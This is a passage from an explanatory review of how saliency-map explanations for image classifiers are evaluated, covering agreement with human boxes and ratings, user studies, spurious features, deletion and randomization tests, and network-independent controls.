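The column for $p = 0$ gives the best evidence that distance from the boxes is related to people's preferences. Here a distance scores only if its nearest map is also the voters' favourite. If all twelve distances missed the favourite, they would all tie for best, but this happened on at most one picture, because Chebyshev's count is only 1. The nearest map by correlation was therefore the favourite on seven or eight of the 17 pictures. Random guessing would find the favourite on about two pictures and always choosing Score-CAM would find it on four, so correlation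 did better than a guess that ignores the boxes.

That result still needs a test on new pictures. Correlation won on more pictures than any of the other eleven distances, but the highest of many noisy counts tends to be partly due to luck. Researchers could choose the distance on one set of pictures and measure its agreement with voters on another. They could also average the overlap scores over all pictures instead of counting wins. Counting wins gives 0 to a distance that comes a close second on every picture, the same as one that comes last every time.

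### Boxing the dog and judging its parts

The two crowds had different tasks. The annotators drew a box around the chihuahua, which marks the object's extent. The voters looked for the map that best explained the chihuahua's most important parts, which is closer to identifying the diagnostic region. A disagreement between a distance and the vote can therefore come from how the tasks were worded rather than from the distance formula.

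In the six-by-six example, suppose all annotators follow their instructions and box the whole dog, while the voters consider the head most important. The map that covers the whole dog then matches the heatmap perfectly, but the map that covers only the head wins the vote. No reasonable distance can rank the head map first, because the whole-dog map's distance is zero. With less extreme maps, the distance that agrees best with the voters might be the one whose bias happens to offset the difference between the two tasks. It could then be a poor choice for boxes drawn under other instructions.

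The mismatch seems to have been mild on these pictures. On n02085620_5542, Costa and colleagues observe that Score-CAM gives more importance to different regions of the dog's body than Smooth Grad-CAM++ does. Score-CAM also got about twice as many votes overall. If its maps were similarly broad on the other pictures, many voters may have been looking for good coverage of the whole dog, as the annotators were. The boxes also varied in a way that brought them closer to the voters' task. On n02085620_1312, most of them lie over the dog's face, and another marked area below it may be a paw.

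Costa and colleagues plan to repeat the study with other networks, more pictures, other classes, and annotations from vision-language models. The larger sample would help separate the distances, but the mismatch between the tasks would remain unless both groups received the same instruction. To measure its effect, researchers could randomly assign half the annotators to box the dog and half to box its most important parts, then compare how well each half's heatmaps predict the votes.

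## Whether the scores predict people's ratings and decisions

The chihuahua study compared its distances with people's votes on only 17 pictures of a single class. Mohseni and colleagues had run a larger test with ratings five years earlier. They also compared two human references, the merged outlines of ten people and a plain cut-out of the object, so their results show whether asking people what matters gives a better reference than the cut-out.

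### Ratings of cat and dog maps

Mohseni and colleagues used the same 100 Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs that they had scored against the outlines and the object masks. The maps came from a VGG-19 network, and each score was 1 minus the map's mean absolute error from the reference.

Then 200 workers from Mechanical Turk rated "how good" the AI was at explaining the cat or dog, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each person rated 14 maps, and the researchers discarded the first four as practice. This left about 20 ratings per map. To correct for generous and strict raters, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating.

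The score based on people's outlines correlated more strongly with the ratings (0.428) than the score based on the object mask did (0.268), although the two scores largely agreed with each other (0.896). The outline score accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings (the square of its correlation), and the mask score for about 7%. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the ratings.

The printed p-values don't fit these correlations. They are 0.002 for the larger correlation and below 0.001 for the smaller one, but because both use the same 100 images, the larger correlation must have the smaller p-value. The correct values would be about 0.00001 and 0.007. One or both correlations may also be copying errors, because the same two numbers appear in the paper's next paragraph, 0.428 as the slope of one regression line and 0.268 as the intercept of another. If the correlations are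 right, the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance, because two such similar scores would normally predict the ratings almost equally well.

Raters knew nothing about the network except what the map showed them. They could only compare the map with their own idea of what identifies a cat, which is also what the annotators had marked. We should therefore expect some agreement between the score and the ratings.

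### Missed parts and shaded background

Mohseni and colleagues found that raters were more critical of maps that missed parts of the animal than of maps that shaded the background. They split the images by type of error and fitted a line to each group. From the bottom to the top of the rating scale, the error fell by 0.306 in the group with missed parts and by 0.121 in the group with shaded background.

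These slopes exaggerate the difference, because errors from missed parts were larger to begin with. As a share of the starting value, the error fell by 58% in one group and 46% in the other. Another observation by Mohseni and colleagues suggests a difference in the opposite direction. Nobody rated any map below 3, although several maps scored below 0.3 against both references. Those maps were for pictures with several cats or dogs, where Grad-CAM had highlighted only one animal. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that raters weren't paying attention, but one highlighted dog may be a good explanation for the label "dog".

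*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) provides better evidence for the bias. Each of its 90 participants saw 60 pictures, each with a Grad-CAM map in nine display settings, and was asked to select every version that captured the object. The instructions said the highlighted region should cover the object and be mostly limited to it. Even so, people accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine versions when the map covered too much, and 2.41 when it covered too little. Part of this gap may come from the display settings, which enlarged or shrank the highlighted area and so could correct one fault more easily than the other.

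The Manhattan distance penalises a missed pixel and a wrongly shaded one equally. A formula that penalises missed pixels more would probably predict ratings better.

Ratings also depend on how a map looks. Mohseni and colleagues repeated their study with LIME, whose maps consist of blocky patches, on the same images and classifier. At a rating of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, their fitted lines give an average error of 0.58 for Grad-CAM's smooth maps and 0.53 for LIME's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, when overlap with the object (IoU) rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heatmap but only 0.4 more versions of a black-and-white mask. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people discount the fainter parts of a heatmap, which they can't do with a mask. They also found that responses varied considerably among maps with nearly the same IoU.

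### Rankings that change with the network

People choosing a saliency method usually want one that works on their own network, which may differ from the one in the published comparison. Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested how much this difference matters. They took the 100 ImageNet pictures and their merged masks from Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, and computed Grad-CAM and XRAI maps for four networks. Two of these, Swin and CaiT, are transformers, which exchange information between patches of the image instead of sliding filters across it.

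| Network | IoU of Grad-CAM | IoU of XRAI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.019 |
| EfficientNet B6 | 0.189 | 0.221 | −0.032 |
| Swin | 0.264 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| CaiT | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.019 |
| Average | 0.192 | 0.145 | 0.047 |

Grad-CAM agreed better with the masks than XRAI on average, but XRAI agreed better on EfficientNet. Morrison and colleagues didn't test whether the EfficientNet difference could be due to chance, though XRAI's creators had also found their method ahead of Grad-CAM on two other convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's average lead comes almost entirely from Swin. Without Swin, the two methods are practically tied, at 0.169 and 0.167.

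Swin has the highest score in the Grad-CAM column and the lowest in the XRAI column. The network and the pictures are the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the saliency methods. The masks can't show which of the two maps describes Swin better. Someone who saw only the XRAI result might conclude that Swin ignores what people consider important, which is the opposite of what the Grad-CAM result suggests.

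Ratings also depend on the network being explained. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) had 24 trained annotators rate explanations from 20 methods on 1,000 images. Saliency maps for ResNet-50 generally got better ratings than maps for two transformer-based models. The researchers suggest this is because many saliency methods were developed on ResNet-50.

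They also trained a model to predict the ratings from the picture with the map laid over it. When raters were asked whether the explanation was consistent with how they would explain the class, the best version's predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' most common answer. A single annotator reached 0.84, although this is somewhat inflated because the annotator's own answer counts towards the most common one. When they were asked whether the explanation was easy to understand, the correlation was 0.25 for the model and 0.72 for a single annotator.

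Kazmierczak and colleagues compared these predicted ratings with an earlier benchmark that measures the distance from human saliency maps, as imitated by a model. It covered three methods:

| Method | Error against imitated human maps (lower is better) | Predicted rating (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.15 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.85 |

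They call the rankings consistent. Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level gradient method that mostly highlights edges, does come last on both measures. However, RISE does much better than Grad-CAM on distance and slightly worse on predicted rating. This is weak evidence either way, because it covers only three methods and the ratings come from a model instead of people.

In another experiment, Kazmierczak and colleagues altered RISE to produce the maps with the highest predicted ratings. These maps were large but didn't always cover the whole object, and some highlighted areas that seemed made up. The researchers conclude that overlap with the object's outline may be an inadequate measure of quality.

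Combining several automatic scores may not help much in predicting people's ratings. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) examined explanations that show how an input would have to change to get a different output. Individual scores mostly correlated weakly with people's ratings, and the correlations varied a lot between datasets. Models that predicted the ratings from several scores often got worse as more scores were added.

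### Deciding whether the classifier is right

People may like a saliency map that is of no use to them, but some researchers don't make this distinction. For example, *There is More to Attention* (2025) compares saliency maps with records of where people looked and argues that such comparisons should take priority over other criteria because "they directly assess human interpretability".

Researchers can test whether the scores predict people's decisions by giving people a task that uses the maps. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had 320 people decide whether labels from ResNet-34, a classifier that is weak by current standards, were correct. Each person saw a picture with the classifier's top label and confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heatmap, three similar training images of the predicted class, or nothing else. The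 classifier was right on a third of the pictures and wrong on another third, and the researchers had altered the remaining third to fool it.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
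| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that gives the highest class score when the rest are hidden. The map of the most eye-catching object came from a separate network that did not use the classifier, so it can't explain the classifier's decision, though it should agree well with boxes around objects. People who saw this map did about as well as those who saw Grad-CAM maps. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, weighted by how often each kind occurs, heatmaps raised accuracy from 84.8% with the classifier's confidence alone to as much as 88.8%.

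Nguyen and colleagues checked whether people were more accurate on images where the heatmap agreed better with ImageNet's boxes. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, accuracy correlated at 0.22 with IoU, 0.21 with the pointing game, and 0.15 with the localisation test, which a map passes if a box drawn from it has an IoU above 0.5 with the human box. For Extremal Perturbation on ImageNet, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see the object themselves.

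This analysis covers only pictures that the classifier labelled correctly, 150 per dataset, because a box around the true object doesn't show where the evidence for a wrong label should be. The right answer was therefore always "yes", so the correlations show whether a well-placed map makes people more willing to accept a correct label, but not whether it helps them catch a mistake, which is usually the reason for having a person check.

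The other limit is noise, because each version of a picture got only about two answers. About 160 people per dataset gave 30 answers each, spread over 450 pictures in five versions. If 80% of people would accept a label, two random people both accept it 64% of the time, making the picture's accuracy appear to be 100%. This noise pushes correlations towards zero, so the true relationship may be stronger than 0.22. A repeat with 20 answers per picture would show whether it is.

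The dog results are directly relevant to the chihuahua study because both involve telling breeds apart. On the altered dog pictures, explanations tended to make people agree with the classifier's wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlighted a broad part of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed. Such heatmaps would score well against an annotation heatmap made from boxes around the whole dog.

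### Recognising the class from the map

In *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021) used the maps in a guessing game. A worker first saw only the 5% of a picture's pixels that ranked highest in a map and chose from several labels. After a wrong answer or "I don't know", more pixels appeared. About 3,200 workers played with 300 pictures of food and 950 of animals, and ten workers played each map. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels shown, so a method scores well if people recognise the object from few pixels.

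| Source of the pixel order | Food | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.639 | 0.752 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.469 | 0.696 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.425 | 0.592 |
| Plain gradients | 0.396 | 0.608 |
| Random | 0.334 | 0.354 |

Lu and colleagues compared this ranking with four automatic scores, none of which uses human marks. All four remove pixels and measure how well a classifier still performs. The score closest to the crowd's results keeps only the highest-ranked pixels of each test image. It put one of the ten pairs of methods in the wrong order on each dataset. The close match isn't surprising, since the classifier has almost the same task as the workers. The score furthest from the crowd's results removes the highest-ranked pixels instead. It put four of the ten pairs in the wrong order, and on food it ranked Grad-CAM below a random order.

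Lu and colleagues think Grad-CAM won because its coarse maps reveal connected patches, while the gradient methods reveal scattered dots. The game mostly measures how recognisable the revealed pieces are. Human marks would probably predict success in the game fairly well, because Linsley and colleagues found that people could recognise animals from a small marked area. But success doesn't depend on whether the classifier used those pieces, so a map of the most eye-catching object might well beat Grad-CAM.

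*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) introduces Orthogonal Semantic Projection, an addition to existing saliency methods, and tests it against human-annotated object masks. It also reports a study in which 200 people saw heatmaps made with and without the addition and had to say which class the model was focusing on. With the addition, they named the right class more often, were more confident, and trusted the explanation more after learning the answer.

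Agreement with an object's outline should matter for this task. If a picture shows a horse and a dog, a map for "horse" has to highlight the horse, or people will misread it. However, the study compares two versions of each method, so it doesn't show that, among maps from one method, those closer to the outline were easier to read.

### Predicting what the classifier will do

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked 166 graduates in information or communication technology to judge a ResNet-50 from its saliency maps. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three pictures with their maps and estimated what percentage of that class the network labels correctly. They also predicted which of six further pictures it would label correctly. Each person saw maps from only one method.

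Kares and colleagues also computed seven automatic scores for the maps. One of them, the Energy Pointing Game, is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the human-drawn boxes around the object, so it needs no threshold.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Share of wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
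| Share of the map's brightness inside the boxes | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Change in the estimates' error when that share rises by 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −0.5 (not significant) |

The share of brightness inside the boxes poorly predicted how well users estimated the network's accuracy. Grad-CAM had the lowest share, but its users made the best estimates. Part of their advantage may come from the display. The original photograph appeared above every map, but it was also clearly visible under Grad-CAM's maps, faint under LIME's and absent under Guided Backpropagation's. Users' ratings were also a poor guide to which method worked best, because the three groups didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction.

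Within a method, people made better estimates for classes whose maps fell more inside the boxes, at least with Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Of the seven scores, Kares and colleagues consider this box-based score the most closely associated with people's estimates.

This finding is based on only 12 classes. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not for other differences between classes, so it probably overstates how certain the associations are. Of the 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed statistically significant associations, seven of them in the unexpected direction. For example, maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly were associated with better estimates. The associations may simply reflect differences in difficulty between classes. If the network does well on a class, its maps may highlight the object more often, and people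 who tend to guess high will also be closer to the truth.

No group worked without maps, so the experiment can't show whether any of the maps helped. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) includes such a group. Its 1,150 participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on seven new pictures without heatmaps, and went through this cycle three times. Whether the heatmaps helped depended on the task:

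- *Huskies and wolves, with a classifier deliberately biased as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.* Averaged over the three rounds, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 82% of the answers, compared with 62% for people without maps.
- *Two families of leaves that can't be told apart by shape.* Plain gradients helped most, with 85% against 75%. Grad-CAM's improvement wasn't significant.
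- *Red foxes and kit foxes from ImageNet, which the classifier often confuses.* None of the six methods helped. Grad-CAM users got 54%, compared with 60% without maps.

The study didn't compare the maps with human marks, although any husky or wolf map that highlighted snow would again score badly against boxes. A common faithfulness score measures how quickly the class score drops when a map's highest-ranked pixels are deleted. It didn't predict usefulness either, and the relationship was weak and possibly negative.

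The fox example shows another limit of object boxes. If the network misclassifies a kit fox as a red fox, people need to know which feature caused the error. But a map that covers the whole fox agrees with a box around the fox, whichever label the network outputs.

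## Whether an explanation should match human attention

Most interpretability papers don't name the criterion they are testing, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe. When researchers grade saliency maps by human marks, their reasoning seems to be this:

1. The classifier labelled the picture correctly, so it used the right evidence.
2. People know what the right evidence is, and they mark it when asked.
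3. A good map shows the evidence the classifier used, so it will match people's marks.

The third statement follows if the first two are true. But ranking methods by their distance from an annotation heatmap is justified only if the reverse is also true, that a map which matches people's marks is a good one. The reverse doesn't follow, because a blob in the centre of the picture often matches people's marks and contains no information about the classifier.

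### Right answers from the wrong evidence

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient Imagenet*, tested how much ImageNet classifiers rely on an object's surroundings. They call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it only tends to appear with it, like the fingers in pictures of band-aids. Their method had four steps:

1. They took a ResNet-50 that had learned to withstand small malicious changes to its input, because single units near the output of such networks often respond to something people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they picked the five units that contributed most to the class score.
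2. Crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated each unit most, with heatmaps, and decided whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. They judged 160 of the 1,160 units spurious, and 93 classes had at least one.
3. For each unit, the researchers took the 65 training pictures of the class that activated it most and used the unit's heatmaps as masks.
4. They added noise inside the masks and measured how much the accuracy of ordinary networks fell.

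An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the pictures of drakes correctly. Noise on spurious regions such as the water lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on core regions such as the bird's head lowered it by at most 4.6%. In 34 of the 93 classes, some spurious region mattered at least 20% more than some core region. That criterion is lenient, because the comparison can be between the most important spurious region and the least important core one. Singla and Feizi also chose the 232 classes that networks label best and worst, so the classes aren't a random sample.

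The overall result doesn't depend on the 34 classes. In four networks, including ResNet-50, adding noise to spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding it to core regions. So a correct prediction is poor evidence that the network relied on the object, at least in classes with a typical background. For the other 139 classes, where workers found nothing spurious among the top five units, a box around the object may be a reasonable reference.

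Sometimes the evidence a model uses has no location in the image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in marketplace reviews. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure. But the real photographs were WebP files and the fakes were JPEGs, and the score fell to 0.7254 when the researchers converted the fakes to WebP. The detector had mostly learned to distinguish file formats, a difference that annotators could not mark with a box.

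### One picture, several correct answers

The experiment with ranked segments showed that people don't always pick the parts of a picture that would help others most. Even if they did, there may be no single correct set of marks. Elisha and colleagues point out that the right map depends on the question. A husky's fur texture helps explain why the label is "husky" rather than "shih-tzu", but not why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. An annotator's box around "the dog" therefore answers a different question from a class activation map for "husky".

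Several answers can be right even when the question is fixed. Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, trained three copies of a network to detect smiles in photographs of faces. They then checked where the peak of each copy's Grad-CAM map fell:

| Copy | Accuracy | Peak on the mouth | Peak on the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 84% of pictures | 2% |
| B | 92% | 0.2% | 54% |
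| C | 93% | 39% | 30% |

People can recognise a smile from the mouth, the cheeks or the eyes. If annotators boxed only mouths, a model that relies on the mouth would look sensible and one that relies on the cheeks or eyes would look broken, even if the two were about equally accurate.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that evaluations should allow for several valid human explanations. For saliency maps, one could compare the map with each annotator's box separately and keep the best score. Comparing it with an average of all the boxes can favour a map that matches a blend no annotator had in mind. But with fifty annotators, one careless box could give a bad map a high score, so a box should count only if several annotators drew similar ones.

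Experts' marks can be incomplete too. Boggust and colleagues showed a dermatologist maps from a network that detects skin cancer, which sometimes shaded the skin around a lesion as well as the lesion. The dermatologist found these maps especially interesting because cancerous cells can lie beyond the visible edge, and wondered whether the network was detecting changes that doctors miss. Comparing such a map with the lesion's outline would lower its score for shading the surrounding skin, even if that skin did contain signs of cancer.

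### What a match or a mismatch can mean

Suppose a picture shows a husky in snow, everyone boxes the husky, and the map shades either the husky or the snow. There are four possibilities:

| | The map is faithful | The map is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier uses the husky** | Map shades the husky: match | Map shades the snow: mismatch |
| **The classifier uses the snow** | Map shades the snow: mismatch | Map shades the husky: match |

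As in the five-pixel example, a mismatch can occur when either the classifier or the map is bad and the other is good. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) credits this observation to Gilpin and colleagues, and *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) adds that you can't tell which one is bad by looking at the map. The match in the lower right is worse because nothing looks wrong even though both the classifier and the map are bad.

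How much a match is worth depends on what one already believes about the classifier. Let $p$ be the probability that the classifier uses the object and $q$ the probability that the map is faithful, and assume that the two are independent. Then

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

Suppose a map has a 0.8 probability of being faithful, the classifier has a probability $p$ of relying on the annotated object rather than the surrounding snow, and an unfaithful map shades whichever of the two the classifier doesn't use. If $p$ is 0.8, a match between the map and the human box raises the probability that the map is faithful to 0.94, while a mismatch is equally likely to come from an unfaithful map or from a classifier that relies on the snow. If $p$ is 0.5, a match leaves the probability at 0.8. If $p$ is 0.3, a match lowers it to 0.63, because a faithful map would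 probably have shaded the snow.

This calculation overstates how informative the comparison is, because it assumes that an unfaithful map highlights the wrong region. A method that highlights whatever is most eye-catching would match the boxes no matter what the classifier used.

### Scoring plausibility separately

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that measures of agreement with people compare an explanation with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. For example, the boxes on a picture of a chihuahua are the same for ResNet-50, a better network and one that guesses at random.

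Optimising for agreement makes the problem worse. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a language model with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to generate its own. These explanations will sound convincing, but they need not reflect how the model reached its decision. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) advises against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods, partly because doing so can produce more explanations that mislead people.

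The two qualities do come apart in practice. Zhang and colleagues scored six methods on photographs of men and women, in which people had marked the relevant areas. The table gives three of the results for a ResNet-18, with faithfulness scores from their test of adding pixels back:

| Method | Overlap with human marks (IoU) | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.344 | 0.363 |
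| RISE | 0.342 | 0.845 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.130 | 0.688 |

Integrated gradients had the best overlap of all six methods and the worst faithfulness score. Someone choosing by overlap alone would have had no reason to prefer RISE. Some of the gap may come from the faithfulness test, because integrated gradients highlights scattered pixels, and a network may not recognise anything in them.

Zhang and colleagues also report correlations between overlap and faithfulness that range from 0.24 to 0.83, depending on the method and the network. These correlations don't help with choosing a method, because each one compares a single method's averages on eight datasets. They only show whether datasets with high overlap also tend to have high faithfulness scores.

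### Planting the evidence

If human annotations can't establish whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need another way to find out what the classifier used. One option is to create images in which they control the evidence.

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, generated pictures in ten classes, nine of which show an artificial cell. Some cells are round, some contain a bar or a plus sign, some are rectangular with borders of different colours, and some have one, three or eight tails. The program that draws each picture also draws the correct heatmap, which is 0 on the background, 0.4 on the cell's body and 0.9 on the features that distinguish its class. The heatmap therefore separates the whole cell from the features that identify its class, which a single box can't do. The three networks they trained reached accuracies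 of 95% to 99%.

Tjoa and Guan admit that the correct heatmaps are "subject to human judgment", as the plain round cell shows. Their program gives the cell's border the value 0.9, but the cells with a bar or a plus sign have a border too. The plain cell differs from these because its middle is empty, and a heatmap has no good way to show that something is missing.

Planted evidence therefore works best when it rules something out. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted shapes onto crowded scenes, which rules out the background because it is the same for every class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, went further and changed the network instead of the pictures. They arranged four photographs in a square and gave each its own classification layer, with no connections between them. Only the top left photograph could influence the score for its class, so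 any shading elsewhere was wrong. They put another photograph of the same class at the bottom right to test whether a method would wrongly shade it.

Grad-CAM shaded both photographs because it gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. If the "dog ear" feature map gets a high weight because of the top left dog, Grad-CAM also shades the bottom right dog's ears, even though the gradient there is zero. LayerCAM, which weights each position separately, avoided this mistake. Rao and colleagues note that their test can't show whether the shading inside the correct photograph is right.

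### Deleting what the map shades

Deletion tests work on ordinary photographs. If a map is right, removing the pixels it highlights should lower the classifier's confidence, and keeping only those pixels should preserve it. Average Drop is a common version. It multiplies the picture by the map, which fades everything the map leaves dark, and measures the loss of confidence:

$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{\max(0,\; Y - O)}{Y} \times 100$$

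Here $Y$ is the confidence for the original picture and $O$ the confidence for the faded one. The result is averaged over many pictures, and lower is better.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, exposed a flaw in this measure with a map they call Fake-CAM. It has the value 1 everywhere except for a single pixel in the top left corner, which is 0. Multiplying a picture by this map hardly changes it, so the confidence hardly drops. They computed the following results for ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images:

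| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 32.99 | 17.49 | 48.48 | 75.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 12.82 | 14.10 | 53.51 | 75.86 |
| Score-CAM | 8.61 | 13.33 | 54.16 | 78.14 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 38.06 | 38.72 | 0.01 |

Fake-CAM has by far the best Average Drop, a metric that generally favours maps that highlight much of the image. Average Drop also favours Score-CAM, which tests masked images in much the same way. Fake-CAM does poorly on the deletion and insertion scores, which gradually remove or add pixels in the map's order of importance.

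Poppi and colleagues propose ADCC as a fix. It combines Average Drop with coherency and complexity. Coherency measures whether a method produces the same map again from the faded picture, and complexity is the map's average brightness, which should be low. ADCC combines the three with a harmonic mean, so a very bad result on any one of them makes the total low, and Fake-CAM scores almost zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues then fooled ADCC with a map that is 0.5 nearly everywhere. Its complexity is only 0.5, and networks can still recognise many pictures at half strength. If the confidence falls by 10% and the coherency is perfect, the ADCC is

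$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1} + \frac{1}{0.5} + \frac{1}{0.9}} = 0.73$$

which is close to the score of a real Grad-CAM map. Their own measure, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD. This test removes the most important pixels first, then starts again with the least important ones, and compares the effects. A grey map contains almost no ranking, so it scores badly.

Domeniconi and colleagues also used their planted shapes to evaluate the measures themselves. They computed maps with ten methods on four networks and checked how well each measure's scores correlated with the maps' similarity to the planted shapes. ARCC's scores correlated best and Average Drop's worst. Many of the shapes are small, which favors any measure that rewards small maps. On a second artificial dataset, drawings of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well, and Average Drop again came last.

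Choosing what should replace the deleted pixels is also difficult. Singla and Feizi used noise because black patches never appear in training. If blacking out part of a picture lowers a network's accuracy, the cause may be the unfamiliar patch rather than the missing evidence. Kuturin and colleagues found that, on one of their detectors, filling the gaps with the average colour instead of a blur reversed whether a family of methods beat a control. But Elisha and colleagues saw consistent trends on their own deletion measures with black, blur, noise and other fillings. A ranking based on one filling should count as provisional.

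### Scrambling the network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler check, which Tjoa and Guan describe. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recompute the map. They measure how similar the old and new maps are, for example with a rank correlation. A network with random weights can't recognise a dog, so the map should change. If it stays nearly the same, it depends on the picture and not on what the network learned.

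An edge detector fails this test, and so does the annotation heatmap, because randomizing the network does not change the boxes that fifty people drew. Yet a saliency method that returned a copy of the heatmap would be at zero distance from the human standard.

Passing the randomization test shows only that the map responds to the model's weights, not that it describes them correctly. The result can also depend on which layers are randomized. If researchers randomize only the final linear layer of ResNet-50, the feature maps stay the same. A class activation map will then tend to have its largest positive or negative values where the feature maps are most active, which is often on the object, so it could keep highlighting the object even though the final layer's weights are random.

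### Controls that ignore the network

Two studies from July 2026 compared saliency maps with controls that don't depend on the network. Both measured overlap with a marked region and the effect of deleting or hiding parts of the picture, so they show how often the two measures disagree.

Kuturin and colleagues repaired their detector and tested 15 explanation methods on 200 photographs in which an AI tool had changed one region. Their three controls were random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the picture. A method passed if blurring the regions it highlighted lowered the detector's score clearly more than blurring random regions did. They measured how much each explanation overlapped the region the tool was asked to change, so the reference doesn't involve human judgement.

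| Map | Extra drop compared with the random map | Overlap with the edited region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | 0.176 | 0.256 |
| Attention rollout (combines a transformer's attention across layers) | 0.159 | 0.360 |
| Pool decomposition (their own method) | 0.045 | 0.138 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025, not a clear difference | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002, not a clear difference | 0.183 |
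| Control: blob in the centre | 0.037, not a clear difference | 0.462 |
| Control: edges | 0.015, not a clear difference | 0.380 |
| Control: random | – | 0.170 |

The blob in the centre overlaps the annotated boxes much more than occlusion does, although it can't explain anything about the detector. Pool decomposition has less overlap than random noise but passes the deletion test. Occlusion may do well on the deletion test partly because it uses the same blurring.

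Twelve of the 15 methods passed, and the three that failed were all variants of class activation mapping. On 60 fully generated pictures, eight methods passed, again including none of these variants. This may not carry over to ResNet-50, because the detector uses a transformer, and class activation maps were designed for convolutional networks. The result also depended on the version of the detector. No method beat the random map with an earlier version that classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, since a map has little to explain when the score barely moves.

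The other study, *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It measured whether a model's attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image, falls inside the boxes that radiologists drew. For MedGemma, a medical model from Google, attention covered 0.037 of the true box, 0.042 of the same box when shifted, and 0.052 of a random box far away. The difference between the true and shifted boxes is within the margin of error, but the attention clearly doesn't favour the true one.

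By itself, this mismatch could mean that MedGemma ignores the finding or that attention is a bad map. To tell these apart, Sadanandan and Behzadan covered the X-ray one patch at a time and recorded how much each patch affected the answer. This gave them a second map, of influence, to compare with the same boxes:

| Model | Share of attention inside the box | Share of influence inside the box |
|---|---|---|
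| MedGemma | 0.087 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.198 | 0.031 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.066 | 0.005 |

MedGemma relied on the boxed region more than its attention suggested, so at least part of the mismatch came from the map. Qwen3-VL's attention agreed best with the radiologists, but the boxed patches had little influence on its answers, which is the deceptive match in the lower right of the husky table. LLaVA-RAD hardly used the X-ray and gave the same answer without it 99.1% of the time. Ranking the three models by attention alone would have put them in the wrong order.

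These models are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. Covering patches can also miss regions the model uses. If both lungs show the same sign of disease, covering one may not change the model's output.

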